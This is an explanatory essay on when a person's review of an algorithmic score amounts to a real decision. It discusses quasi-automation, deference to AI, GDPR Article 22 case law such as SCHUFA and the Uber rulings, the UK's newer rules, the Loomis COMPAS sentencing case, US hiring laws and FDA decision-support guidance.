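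The reply may have been accurate, but it doesn't account for how closer scrutiny leads to more refusals. If two nationalities each had 10 flawed applications in every 100, officials might find 9 of them in the group they checked closely and 3 in the group they checked briefly. They would then refuse the first group three times as often, even though they had judged every file honestly.

Much depends on which cases reach a person. Palmiotto also discusses ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation scheme, whose rules let software approve applicants when its checks find nothing and send the rest to an official. Norway handles some residence and citizenship applications similarly. A bank could do the same by letting software approve 495 applicants and pass 5 doubtful ones to the officer. It would automate as many cases as before, but a person would consider everyone who faced a refusal.

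### Quasi-automation

*Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) describes *quasi-automation*, in which a person serves only as a rubber stamp in an otherwise automated system. The loan officer with a few seconds per file is an example. Wagner cites an estimate that an EU border guard has an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. At that speed, the loan officer would get through 2,400 files in an eight-hour day.

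People can also defer to an algorithm for reasons other than haste. Wagner describes police who search air passengers whom an algorithm has picked out from booking records. Officers are free in theory to ignore a tip, but Wagner thinks it very unlikely that they would, partly because the searches also test the system. Even a search that finds nothing provides useful data, so believing a passenger is harmless is no reason to skip it. Officers, unlike the system's developers, are personally liable for mistakes.

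Wagner proposes seven signs of quasi-automation. Three overlap with the criteria above: too little time, missing information and too little power to change the result. Wagner adds poor qualifications, lack of support and having to adapt to the system rather than the system adapting to its user. Support matters for people such as the moderators who review disturbing images for Facebook. The last sign is heavy personal liability, because an employer may keep a person in the process mainly to take the blame. Wagner et al. (2025) also ask what options the person has. For example, a loan officer whose screen offers only "lend" and "decline" can't suggest a smaller loan.

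Wagner's test of power is open to question, however, because it requires people to use their authority to change the result regularly, not just to have it. An officer with excellent software would seldom have reason to overrule it, so one who nearly always agrees with it may be either careless or sensible.

### When the software is the better judge

Suppose the software correctly predicts repayment in 90 of 100 files and the officer in 80. They disagree on 20 files, and the software is right about 15 of those. She gets 90 right if she always follows the software, but can expect to get only 85 right if she uses her own prediction in a random half of the disagreements.

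The track-record argument supports what Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls *AI preemptionism*. According to this view, the output of a system known to be more reliable than its user should replace the user's own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them. The idea comes from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who extended Raz's account of authority from action to belief. If this view is correct, a rational officer accepts the software's advice without weighing it, so her review adds nothing.

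Lange rejects the view and argues that three familiar objections to it are stronger for machines than for human experts. First, experts can overlook something a layperson knows, and a machine's impressive record tempts users to assume its answer already accounts for everything. Second, people can get stuck trusting a bad authority. They may catch a human expert in an inconsistency, but a machine's answers show no hesitation or self-doubt that would put them on guard. Third, someone who gives up their own reasons should get better ones in return, but a doctor who defers to an unexplained diagnosis gives up medical reasoning and receives only an answer.

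Lange's alternative is a *total evidence* view, on which the output counts as one contributory reason among the user's others. In practice, the user defers by default but should withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
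- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

The last of these can make the officer valuable even though she is the worse forecaster. Suppose she overrides the software on only 6 of the 20 disputed files, where she has seen something recent such as a new employment contract, and is right about 4 of them. Together they get 92 right, more than either would alone. Lange considers this kind of contribution a reason for meaningful human control that doesn't depend on moral arguments about responsibility. It should also help experts keep their skills, because they have to stay alert for exceptions.

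But Lange's rule is closer to preemptionism than the definition suggests. When none of the four exceptions applies, the officer defers to the score without weighing the applicant's merits against it. This makes the score more like a presumption she can rebut than ordinary advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003) describes critics of Raz who similarly think legal obligations create a rebuttable presumption that people should set competing reasons aside. A preemptionist could also accept most of the exceptions, since pre-emption has a limited scope and need not cover evidence that the system is broken. The practical dispute is therefore mostly about how hard users should look for exceptions.

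In a later paper, *Calibrated Epistemic Deference to Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare*, Lange says the weight given to an output should be proportional to its demonstrated reliability and other factors. That seems sensible, but it implies that advice gradually becomes a decision as the software improves. Lange thinks few current systems meet the standard for strong deference, though some narrow medical imaging tools come close. More systems will presumably meet it in time.

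Even then, the forecast could remain advice, because the officer would still have to decide whether to lend. She can accept that an applicant has a one in five chance of defaulting and still approve the loan because it is small and would keep a shop open. She loses that choice only when the bank adds a rule to decline everyone whose chance of defaulting is above one in ten. The forecast then determines who gets a loan, and managers have made most of the decision by setting the threshold, as at the housing agency.

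### Civil servants and consultants

Much of this is also true of human advisers. A minister may sign dozens of papers in an evening, each with a recommendation at the top. Civil servants have chosen which options to include and presented the one they prefer favourably. A board that pays consultants for a report may find it awkward to reject the conclusion. If such influence turned advice into a decision, ministers and boards would decide very little.

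Philosophers disagree about how far the comparison holds. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend it against Boisseau's criticism. They argue that AI can be a source of epistemic authority without being an expert, and that the categories of expert and scientific instrument may overlap. For the officer, three differences between software and a human adviser matter more than whether the software is called an expert or an instrument.

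One difference between human and software errors is scale. A civil servant who misunderstands a rule will mishandle only their own cases, whereas a fault in a scoring program affects every file it scores until someone notices.

Uniformity among advisers may matter more. Suppose five banks each wrongly refuse one good applicant in ten. If their mistakes were independent, all five would refuse only one good applicant in 100,000. If they all relied on the same software and data, all five would refuse the same one in ten. Human advisers share prejudices and training, so their mistakes are never fully independent, but a refused applicant can at least hope that the next adviser will judge differently.

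The third difference is opacity. A minister can ask an adviser why they left out an option, and learn something from a hesitant answer. Lange points out that human experts work within a shared framework, so others can partly reconstruct their reasoning even when they don't explain it. Advisers may also serve someone else's interests, as when consultants recommend work they hope to sell. Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, accepts that it would be hard to verify that a personal AI adviser isn't secretly promoting a third party's values. One advantage of software is that testers can give it the same file a thousand times with small changes, whereas a civil servant would soon notice the repetition.

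### Several lines, mostly blurred

No single line separates advising from deciding. It is usually clear who has the last word and whether anyone looked at a given applicant. But freedom, information, reasons and influence all come in degrees, and an arrangement can score well on one and badly on another.

The most useful test of whether a person really decided is probably to ask whether the outcome would have changed if the officer could have found good evidence that the software was wrong about this applicant. This test resembles the tracking condition, applied to one person's contribution. An officer who usually defers can still pass, like the doctor who trusts a reliable blood test. The few-seconds arrangement fails, and so does screening for the 495 people whose evidence never reached the officer.

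The software was the same in all five arrangements, so a firm that sells such a program can't promise that the program will only advise. That depends on how the buyer uses it.

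## When does European and British law treat a machine's output as the decision?

In the European Union, the main rule on whether a person or a machine made a decision is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A refusal of housing benefit, for example, has legal effects. The GDPR's own examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

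In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), called the right in Article 22 "a prohibition in principle", which an organisation can break even if nobody complains. An organisation may fully automate a decision only if automation is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

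Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a person takes a real part in the decision, the article and its safeguards don't apply. On a literal reading, one click by an official would be enough to avoid them. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, from the London barristers' chambers Cloisters, notes that the word "solely" had long caused concern.

Europe's data protection regulators tried to prevent this in guidelines that they last revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, which Zwenne (2022) quotes, a decision is not solely automated if software in effect makes a recommendation and a person reviews it and takes other factors into account in the final decision. But the review can't be merely symbolic. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the guidelines require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

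The housing official has the authority. But someone who signs 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which leaves little time to consider other factors. The guidelines don't bind courts, and they set no minimum time. (Article 14 of the EU's AI Act separately requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, but it doesn't define a solely automated decision.)

### A credit score that was a decision

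SCHUFA is a private German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. It groups each person with others who share certain characteristics and assumes they will behave alike. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase data she believed was wrong.

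SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, because these were trade secrets. Like the firm that sold the housing software, it also argued that it only sent information to its business partners, who made the decisions.

The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The judges there noticed a gap in the law. If only the lender made a decision, the lender would have to explain the logic behind it without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have no duty to tell OQ. They asked the CJEU whether the score itself counts as a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

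On 7 December 2023 the CJEU ruled that it does. The judges took the conditions of Article 22 in turn:

- *Is there a decision?* The GDPR doesn't define the word. Its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure", and the judges considered this broad enough to cover the result of a calculation.
- *Is it solely automated?* Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's computers produced the score.
- *Does it have a significant effect?* The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, too low a score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

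The ruling was effective because the judges treated the score, rather than the lender's later refusal, as the decision. If they had started from the refusal, a loan officer who glanced at the file might have been enough to take the case outside Article 22. They asked instead whether a person had taken part in producing the score, and no one had. The lender had the authority to refuse OQ, but the judges gave more weight to the score's influence. They reasoned that if the score counted only as a preparatory step, companies could avoid Article 22 by having one company produce the score and another act on it.

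SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applied. The law firm Michalsons reports that the case went back to the Wiesbaden court to rule on whether German law provided one. The judges there had already expressed serious doubts, because the German statute regulates how companies use a score but not how they produce it.

### What "draws strongly" leaves open

It is unclear how strongly a lender must rely on a score before the law treats the score as the decision. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, points out that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of what lenders do. A bank that refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores presumably draws strongly on the scores, but it is harder to say whether a bank that refuses 70 does. A high refusal rate also doesn't prove that the scores influenced the decisions. If most people with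 low scores have unpaid debts that the loan officer can see for herself, she might refuse nearly all of them without any score.

The test also depends on how SCHUFA's customer uses the score. The same score would seem to be a decision if a bank follows it almost automatically, but only information if the bank treats it as a minor factor. SCHUFA would therefore have to know how each bank uses its scores to know its own legal duties.

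The ruling also may not cover organisations that produce their own scores. The CJEU stressed that three parties were involved in OQ's case. The housing agency runs its software on its own records, so it can't say that another company holds the explanation, and the argument about a gap in the law is weaker. The court's broad definition of a decision might still cover the agency's score.

The ruling also leaves some processes with several stages unresolved. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), the Dutch data protection authority, advised that public bodies don't need a specific law to use software that selects cases for checks, if a person then assesses those cases in a meaningful way. The public bodies must first investigate and deal with the risk of discrimination, and reassess it periodically. The Home Office's visa tool, which sorted applicants partly by nationality, would probably not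 have met that condition easily.

### What the person must be told

A person subject to a solely automated decision can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer as not creditworthy enough.

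The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles that it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a detailed account of every step of the calculation isn't enough. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have led to a different result. For example, the agency might tell the housing claimant that her score would have been 61 instead of 74 if it had used this year's income. Because the threshold was 70, she could then see that she would have qualified for the benefit with the newer figure.

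Dun & Bradstreet, like SCHUFA, cited trade secrets as a reason to withhold information. The court acknowledged this concern but ruled that companies can't judge it themselves. They must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access in cases involving trade secrets.

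### The risk team in Kraków

Nobody at SCHUFA reviewed OQ's score, so the CJEU did not need to decide what makes a review genuine. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had faced that question eight months earlier, on 4 April 2023, when it ruled on three linked cases brought by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

In one of them, Uber had permanently closed the accounts of four drivers whom it accused of fraud. *Uber judgment*, by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati, reports Uber's defence that software searched for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Uber said its internal protocols required them to examine other facts as well as the software's information. As described, this process was close to what the regulators' guidelines required, and a lower court had accepted that people were sufficiently involved.

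The appeal judges wanted evidence that Uber's staff had affected the decisions. For three of the drivers, Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the outcome, and nothing showed that anyone had contacted the drivers or heard their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the team worked in Kraków, and that the court had no examples or figures for drivers the team had spoken to before making a temporary block permanent. Uber had not shown that the reviews were "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the words quoted by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court. The decisions were therefore solely automated, and Uber had broken Article 22.

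The remaining driver lost on this point. Uber said its staff had interviewed the driver before closing the account, and the driver did not dispute it. The judges found that this made real human intervention plausible.

These different results show that a company needs evidence about the particular case and can't rely on its written procedure. This is a useful protection, because the housing agency could no longer win by producing its rules on who may sign. But an interview is weak evidence that a person decided, since an employee can listen to someone and then do what the software recommended anyway. The court asked whether people had taken part, which is easier to prove than whether they would have changed the outcome if the driver had given a good explanation.

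The rulings covered more than closed accounts. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber, Ola found to violate drivers' rights* lists ride assignments, price calculations, drivers' ratings and fraud probability scores among the decisions that met the legal test. The companies had to explain the main factors and their relative weight in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons, and could not withhold everything as a trade secret. In October 2023, the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had still not obeyed the ruling, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* by the drivers' union ADCU.

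Metikoš calls the rulings only a partial victory. The appeal court held that the right to an explanation applies only to solely automated decisions, so people lose it when an employee formally decides, even if an algorithm played a crucial part. Metikoš prefers the broader view that Austria's data protection authority took in 2020. The SCHUFA ruling has since reduced the problem by treating some scores as decisions, and the EU's 2024 AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation for some high-risk systems.

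### An €825 million fine

In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR. The case began in 2020, when the CNIL, the French data protection authority, received a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), software had temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud and had blocked others, temporarily or permanently, for low customer ratings.

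The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions, so the fine shows that breaking Article 22 can be very expensive but doesn't clarify how careful a review has to be. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) reports that the authority says the violations have stopped, while Uber is appealing and says that people now take part in these decisions. The standard of review may therefore matter more in future, because drivers who challenge the new arrangement will have to argue about the quality of the review.

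Uber also faces a Dutch class action over pay. Stichting WIE International, a foundation that represents drivers, alleges in its *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* that Uber's software sets their pay and allocates rides without human involvement. Its economists estimate that 48 per cent of the drivers in a Dutch sample came to earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. No court has yet ruled on these claims. They raise a practical difficulty for Article 22, because nobody could review every fare before a driver accepts it. Uber would have to fit its pricing within one of the exceptions or show that a single fare doesn't affect a driver significantly.

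### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would change Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions to a permission with conditions. The proposal would also let a company treat automation as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could make the same decision. A bank with plenty of loan officers could then use the contract exception without showing why it needed software to decide.

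The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, were less keen. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that their first compromise draft dropped the change. But Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes a later draft whose preamble states that people have the right not to be subject to automated processing except under specific conditions. This wording is closer to the present law than to the Commission's permission.

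The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes changes to the rules on sensitive data and cookies, among others, but mentions none to Article 22. Talks between the institutions can start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. Until they adopt a new text, the existing article and the SCHUFA ruling continue to apply.

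### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since gone further than the Council seems willing to. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force in February 2026.

Article 22A puts the idea of a genuine review into the statute. It counts a decision as solely automated when people had "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone's characteristics or predict their behaviour. The housing agency's risk score is profiling, so a court would have to consider its role. The article doesn't specify how much profiling is too much.

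Article 22B limits the prohibition mainly to decisions that use sensitive data. Such decisions still need explicit consent, or else a contractual or legal basis together with a substantial public interest. Organisations may fully automate most other significant decisions if they follow Article 22C, which requires them to tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement.

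A European bank that admits its software decides alone may be breaking the law, so it has a strong reason to claim that a person was involved. A British bank can often admit this and provide the safeguards, which could make British organisations more candid. But if the housing agency persuades a court that its official was meaningfully involved, the claimant loses the right under Article 22C to ask for a person to intervene. A rather weak review before the decision could therefore deprive her of a better one afterwards, although she would still have any right of appeal under benefits law.

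The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, described what it expected from reviewers in its guidance on AI and data protection, written under the old Article 22. Reviewers must play an active part and not apply recommendations routinely. They should weigh and interpret the software's output, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to reject that output. The housing official who never opens the payslip would fail most of these requirements. Someone who reads every file but gives the score too much weight is a harder case, because automation bias can affect people who are trying to do the job properly.

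British courts don't have to follow SCHUFA, which the CJEU decided after Britain left the EU, though they may take it into account. A credit agency could therefore still argue in a British court that it only advises. The wording of Article 22A somewhat supports this argument, because the test concerns human involvement in "the taking of the decision", and a court might conclude that the bank takes that decision.

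The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found on 14 September 2026 that having a human present is not enough by itself. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee's report, describes software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The committee also objected that powerful developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to find and prevent faults. It called for a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses.

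The government had two months to respond. Burnham has since indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). For now, claimants must rely on Articles 22A to 22D and on older law.

### The duty to inquire

Some of that older law applies whether or not a decision was automated. In 1976 voters in Tameside, near Manchester, elected a council that wanted to keep several selective grammar schools. The previous council had planned to turn them into comprehensives, which take children of all abilities. The education secretary ordered the new council to carry out the old plan, arguing that it was unreasonable to change course so late.

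The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the minister in *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (reported in 1977). Lord Diplock said that a decision-maker must ask the right question and "take reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information". The minister had not established that the council's plan was unworkable, so he had no adequate basis for calling it unreasonable.

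Samiul Huq applies this duty to officials who act on AI recommendations. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* makes the related point that a council may struggle to defend a decision in court if it can't explain where its key data came from or how relevant and reliable they are.

The housing claimant could rely on this duty without arguing over the word "solely". She wouldn't have to prove that the official rubber-stamped the output, because even an official who thought hard about the case may have failed to find out something essential. She also wouldn't have to show how the software works. She could ask what the official knew about her income, how old the figure was and whether anyone tried to check it.

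But the duty is fairly weak. It binds only public bodies, so it wouldn't help OQ against a private lender. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* treats it as part of the courts' review of whether a decision was rational, and judges generally let the public body choose how much to investigate. They intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The agency might also reply that running the software was its inquiry, and that checking several databases is more thorough than anything the official could do in an afternoon.

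That reply would be reasonable if the databases were up to date and nothing suggested a mistake. It would be much less convincing if the claimant had sent a recent payslip that contradicted the score and the official had not opened it. Even if the claimant won, the court would normally tell the agency to decide again, and the agency could lawfully refuse her a second time after reading the payslip.

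## How does American law treat a score that a person is free to ignore?

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR. Whether a score counts as advice or as a decision depends on the field and often on the state. In the best-known American ruling, a court allowed a judge to use a score calculated by a secret method when imposing a prison sentence, largely because the judge was free to disagree with the score.

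### Eric Loomis's sentence

In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected to a drive-by shooting. Loomis said he had only driven the car afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the others, but the judge could still take them into account.

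Before Eric Loomis was sentenced, a corrections officer prepared a report that included scores from COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses an offender's criminal file and an interview to score three risks from 1 to 10: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general, and reoffending violently. Loomis scored high on all three. The Wisconsin Supreme Court explained in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) that the scores compare an offender with a group of similar people and don't predict what that offender will do.

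The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. The prosecutor still cited them as reasons for the sentence. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". In ruling out probation, the judge mentioned the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment tools. Loomis received six years in prison and five years of supervision.

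He asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of COMPAS had violated due process, the constitutional right to fair legal procedure, in three ways:

- He had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, but Northpointe's method was a trade secret, so he couldn't check the scores.
- He had a right to an individual sentence, but the scores described a group.
- COMPAS took his gender into account.

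An expert witness, David Thompson, testified that judges don't know whether COMPAS compares offenders with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The trial judge refused the request for a new sentencing hearing. He said the scores had only corroborated other findings and he would have imposed the same sentence without them.

### Why the court allowed the score

The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence in July 2016. On accuracy, it reasoned that Loomis could have corrected any mistakes in the data because COMPAS used only public records and his own answers. It held that the sentence was individual enough because the score was not its only basis and the judge had the information and discretion to disagree with the score. It also held that including gender made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis hadn't shown the judge considered his gender.

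The reasoning about accuracy is weak, because an offender who confirms that the file correctly lists two earlier arrests still can't tell whether they raised the score from 4 to 5 or from 4 to 9. A customer seeking a €10 phone contract in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* had a right to a better explanation than Loomis got before going to prison.

The court did restrict how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the scores to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and they must explain which other factors support the sentence. They may consider the scores when they assess whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community. Every report that includes COMPAS scores must also carry five warnings:

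- Northpointe's trade secrets prevent it from disclosing how it calculates the scores.
- The scores rely on group data, so they can't identify particular high-risk individuals.
- COMPAS uses a national sample, and nobody has validated it for Wisconsin.
- Studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- Northpointe developed it for decisions that the corrections department makes after sentencing.

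The rule that a risk score may not determine whether someone goes to prison is hard to reconcile with what happened to Loomis. The judge cited risk assessment tools when ruling out probation, and a judge who finds that someone can't be supervised safely in the community has usually decided to imprison them. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the judge's use of the scores because other, independent factors supported the sentence, so the scores had not been "determinative".

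Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to stress that the court was allowing judges to *consider* the scores, but not to *rely* on them. The Wisconsin Department of Justice drew the same distinction when Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to take his case. Its *Brief in Opposition* (2017) described a judge who "considers—but does not base the sentence upon" the assessment. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

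### What a warning can't show

The difference between considering a score and relying on it is how much weight the judge gives it, and nobody had measured that. Suppose a judge would have imposed five years without the score and imposes six after seeing it. The judge can cite the crime, the offender's history and the record under supervision for either sentence, so the written reasons would look the same. Like the loan officer who saw the score before reading the file, the trial judge couldn't know that the scores had made no difference. Researchers have since run experiments on how risk scores affect judges.

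The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *State v. Loomis* (2017), argues that the warnings are unlikely to make judges suitably sceptical. The warnings mention "questions" about minority offenders but don't indicate how serious the problem might be. The comment cites an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled Black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. A judge can't tell from the warning whether to treat an 8 as a 7 or as a 4. Some judges may discount the scores too much and imprison people who pose little risk. Others may be unable to put a high number out of their minds, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

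Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that her own court had struggled to understand COMPAS. She wanted trial judges to record the tool's strengths and weaknesses in each case. The comment recommends stricter measures, such as excluding tools whose makers keep their methods secret.

In the court's defense, judges estimated the risk of reoffending long before COMPAS, often by instinct and without any warnings attached. They would still make those estimates if the score were excluded. Whether that would be better for defendants depends on how accurate and how biased judges are without the score, and the court had no evidence about either.

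### One hiring tool under four laws

Legislators and regulators have tried to define how much a tool may contribute before special rules apply. Their tests give different answers even for the same software. Suppose a company receives 200 applications for a supervisor's job, and a program gives each one a score out of 100. The company could use the scores in three ways:

| Law | Test | Recruiter reads all 200 files, but the score counts most | Recruiter reads all 200 files, and the score is one of five equal criteria | Software rejects 180 applicants and the recruiter reads 20 files |
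|---|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy regulations | Replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Escapes | Escapes | Covered for the 180 |
| Colorado's 2024 act (never in force) | Is a substantial factor | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Materially influences the decision | Covered | Probably covered | Covered |
| New York City's hiring law | Substantially assists or replaces discretion | Covered | Probably escapes | Covered |

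Under California's final regulations, as quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), a business "substantially replaces" human decision-making if it uses a system's output to make a decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires the reviewer to know how to interpret and use the output, to analyse it along with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to change the decision based on that analysis.

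This is much more demanding than a signature, but a recruiter who carefully reads all 200 files would meet it, even if she followed the score every time. The tool then falls outside the regulations, and applicants lose the rights the National Law Review describes, to opt out and to find out how the company used the tool. An earlier version of the rules, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, also covered software that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, which would probably have included the recruiter's tool. The agency narrowed the definition in May 2025 after widespread criticism.

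Colorado's 2024 act applied to AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions, including those about jobs, housing, finance and medical care. Any AI output counted as a substantial factor if it assisted a decision and could alter it. All three uses of the hiring tool would have met this test, because in each the score could alter the outcome, regardless of who made the final decision.

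The act never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and it then faced a federal lawsuit and heavy criticism from industry. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the attorney general agreed not to enforce it while a replacement was pending. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

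The new act covers technology that "materially influences" a decision. According to Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules With Decision-Focused Framework*, this means the output must be more than a trivial factor and must do something such as rank, score or recommend. The hiring tool would very likely still be covered. A company might avoid the act by using the score only to break ties, if ties were rare.

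The company's duties changed more. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new act drops the general duty of care and the annual impact assessments. Companies must instead tell people in advance that they use the technology and explain unfavourable outcomes. A rejected applicant can also ask for meaningful human review, according to Mondaq's *What to Know About Colorado's Repeal and Replacement*. Unlike British law, Colorado's law therefore offers a second review even when a person took part in the first. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

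New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of certain hiring tools, publish a summary and notify candidates. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The city's rules interpret this phrase narrowly, so a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

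A company can easily get around the comparison of weights, perhaps by accident. Suppose the company awards up to 20 points each for experience, a licence, references, availability and the software's score. No criterion outweighs the others, so the tool probably falls outside the rule. But if nearly every applicant gets full marks on the other four, the software's score determines almost the whole ranking, because a criterion's influence depends on how much applicants differ on it as well as on its official weight.

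A biased tool that falls outside these laws can still be illegal, because employers must obey discrimination law whether a person or a program chooses. But when these laws don't apply, a rejected applicant may never learn that a program was involved, and so may have no reason to sue.

### A doctor who can check the reasons

American medical law uses a different kind of test. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, a program must not analyse medical images or certain signals. It must work with medical information and give its recommendations to a health professional. Its maker must also intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so as not to "rely primarily" on it, according to the statute as quoted by Hooper Lundy. A program that fails any of these conditions is still legal,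 but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate it as a device.

The last condition concerns what the doctor can find out. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that makers state the software's intended use, the patients it is for and the data it needs, and describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm. Northpointe would have had trouble meeting a rule like this for COMPAS, because it wouldn't disclose how the software weighted the factors. Wisconsin's court warned judges about this secrecy but let them keep using the scores. The medical rule, by contrast, gives makers a reason to disclose how their software works.

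In January, the FDA revised its guidance in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Previously, exempt software had to offer a list of options. The agency won't enforce its device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A doctor who sees one answer has less prompting to think of alternatives, so it matters more that she can review the reasons for it.

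Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that, under the guidance, software for time-critical decisions may also fail the independent-review condition because there is too little time for review. For example, a warning that a patient needs treatment within minutes may give a doctor no more chance to check it than the Phalanx gives its supervisor. But the FDA hasn't defined "time-critical".

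Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the guidance never mentions artificial intelligence, although the FDA's commissioner promoted it as a way to encourage AI innovation. A doctor may learn how reliable a complex model usually is from a description of how the company trained and tested it, but not why it suggested a particular diagnosis for a particular patient. It is unclear whether such a description counts as the "basis" of a recommendation, which matters a great deal for software whose individual recommendations can't be explained. The test also depends on what the maker intends, so a program could remain exempt even in a hospital where doctors accept everything it recommends.

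### Insurers and the doctor's decision

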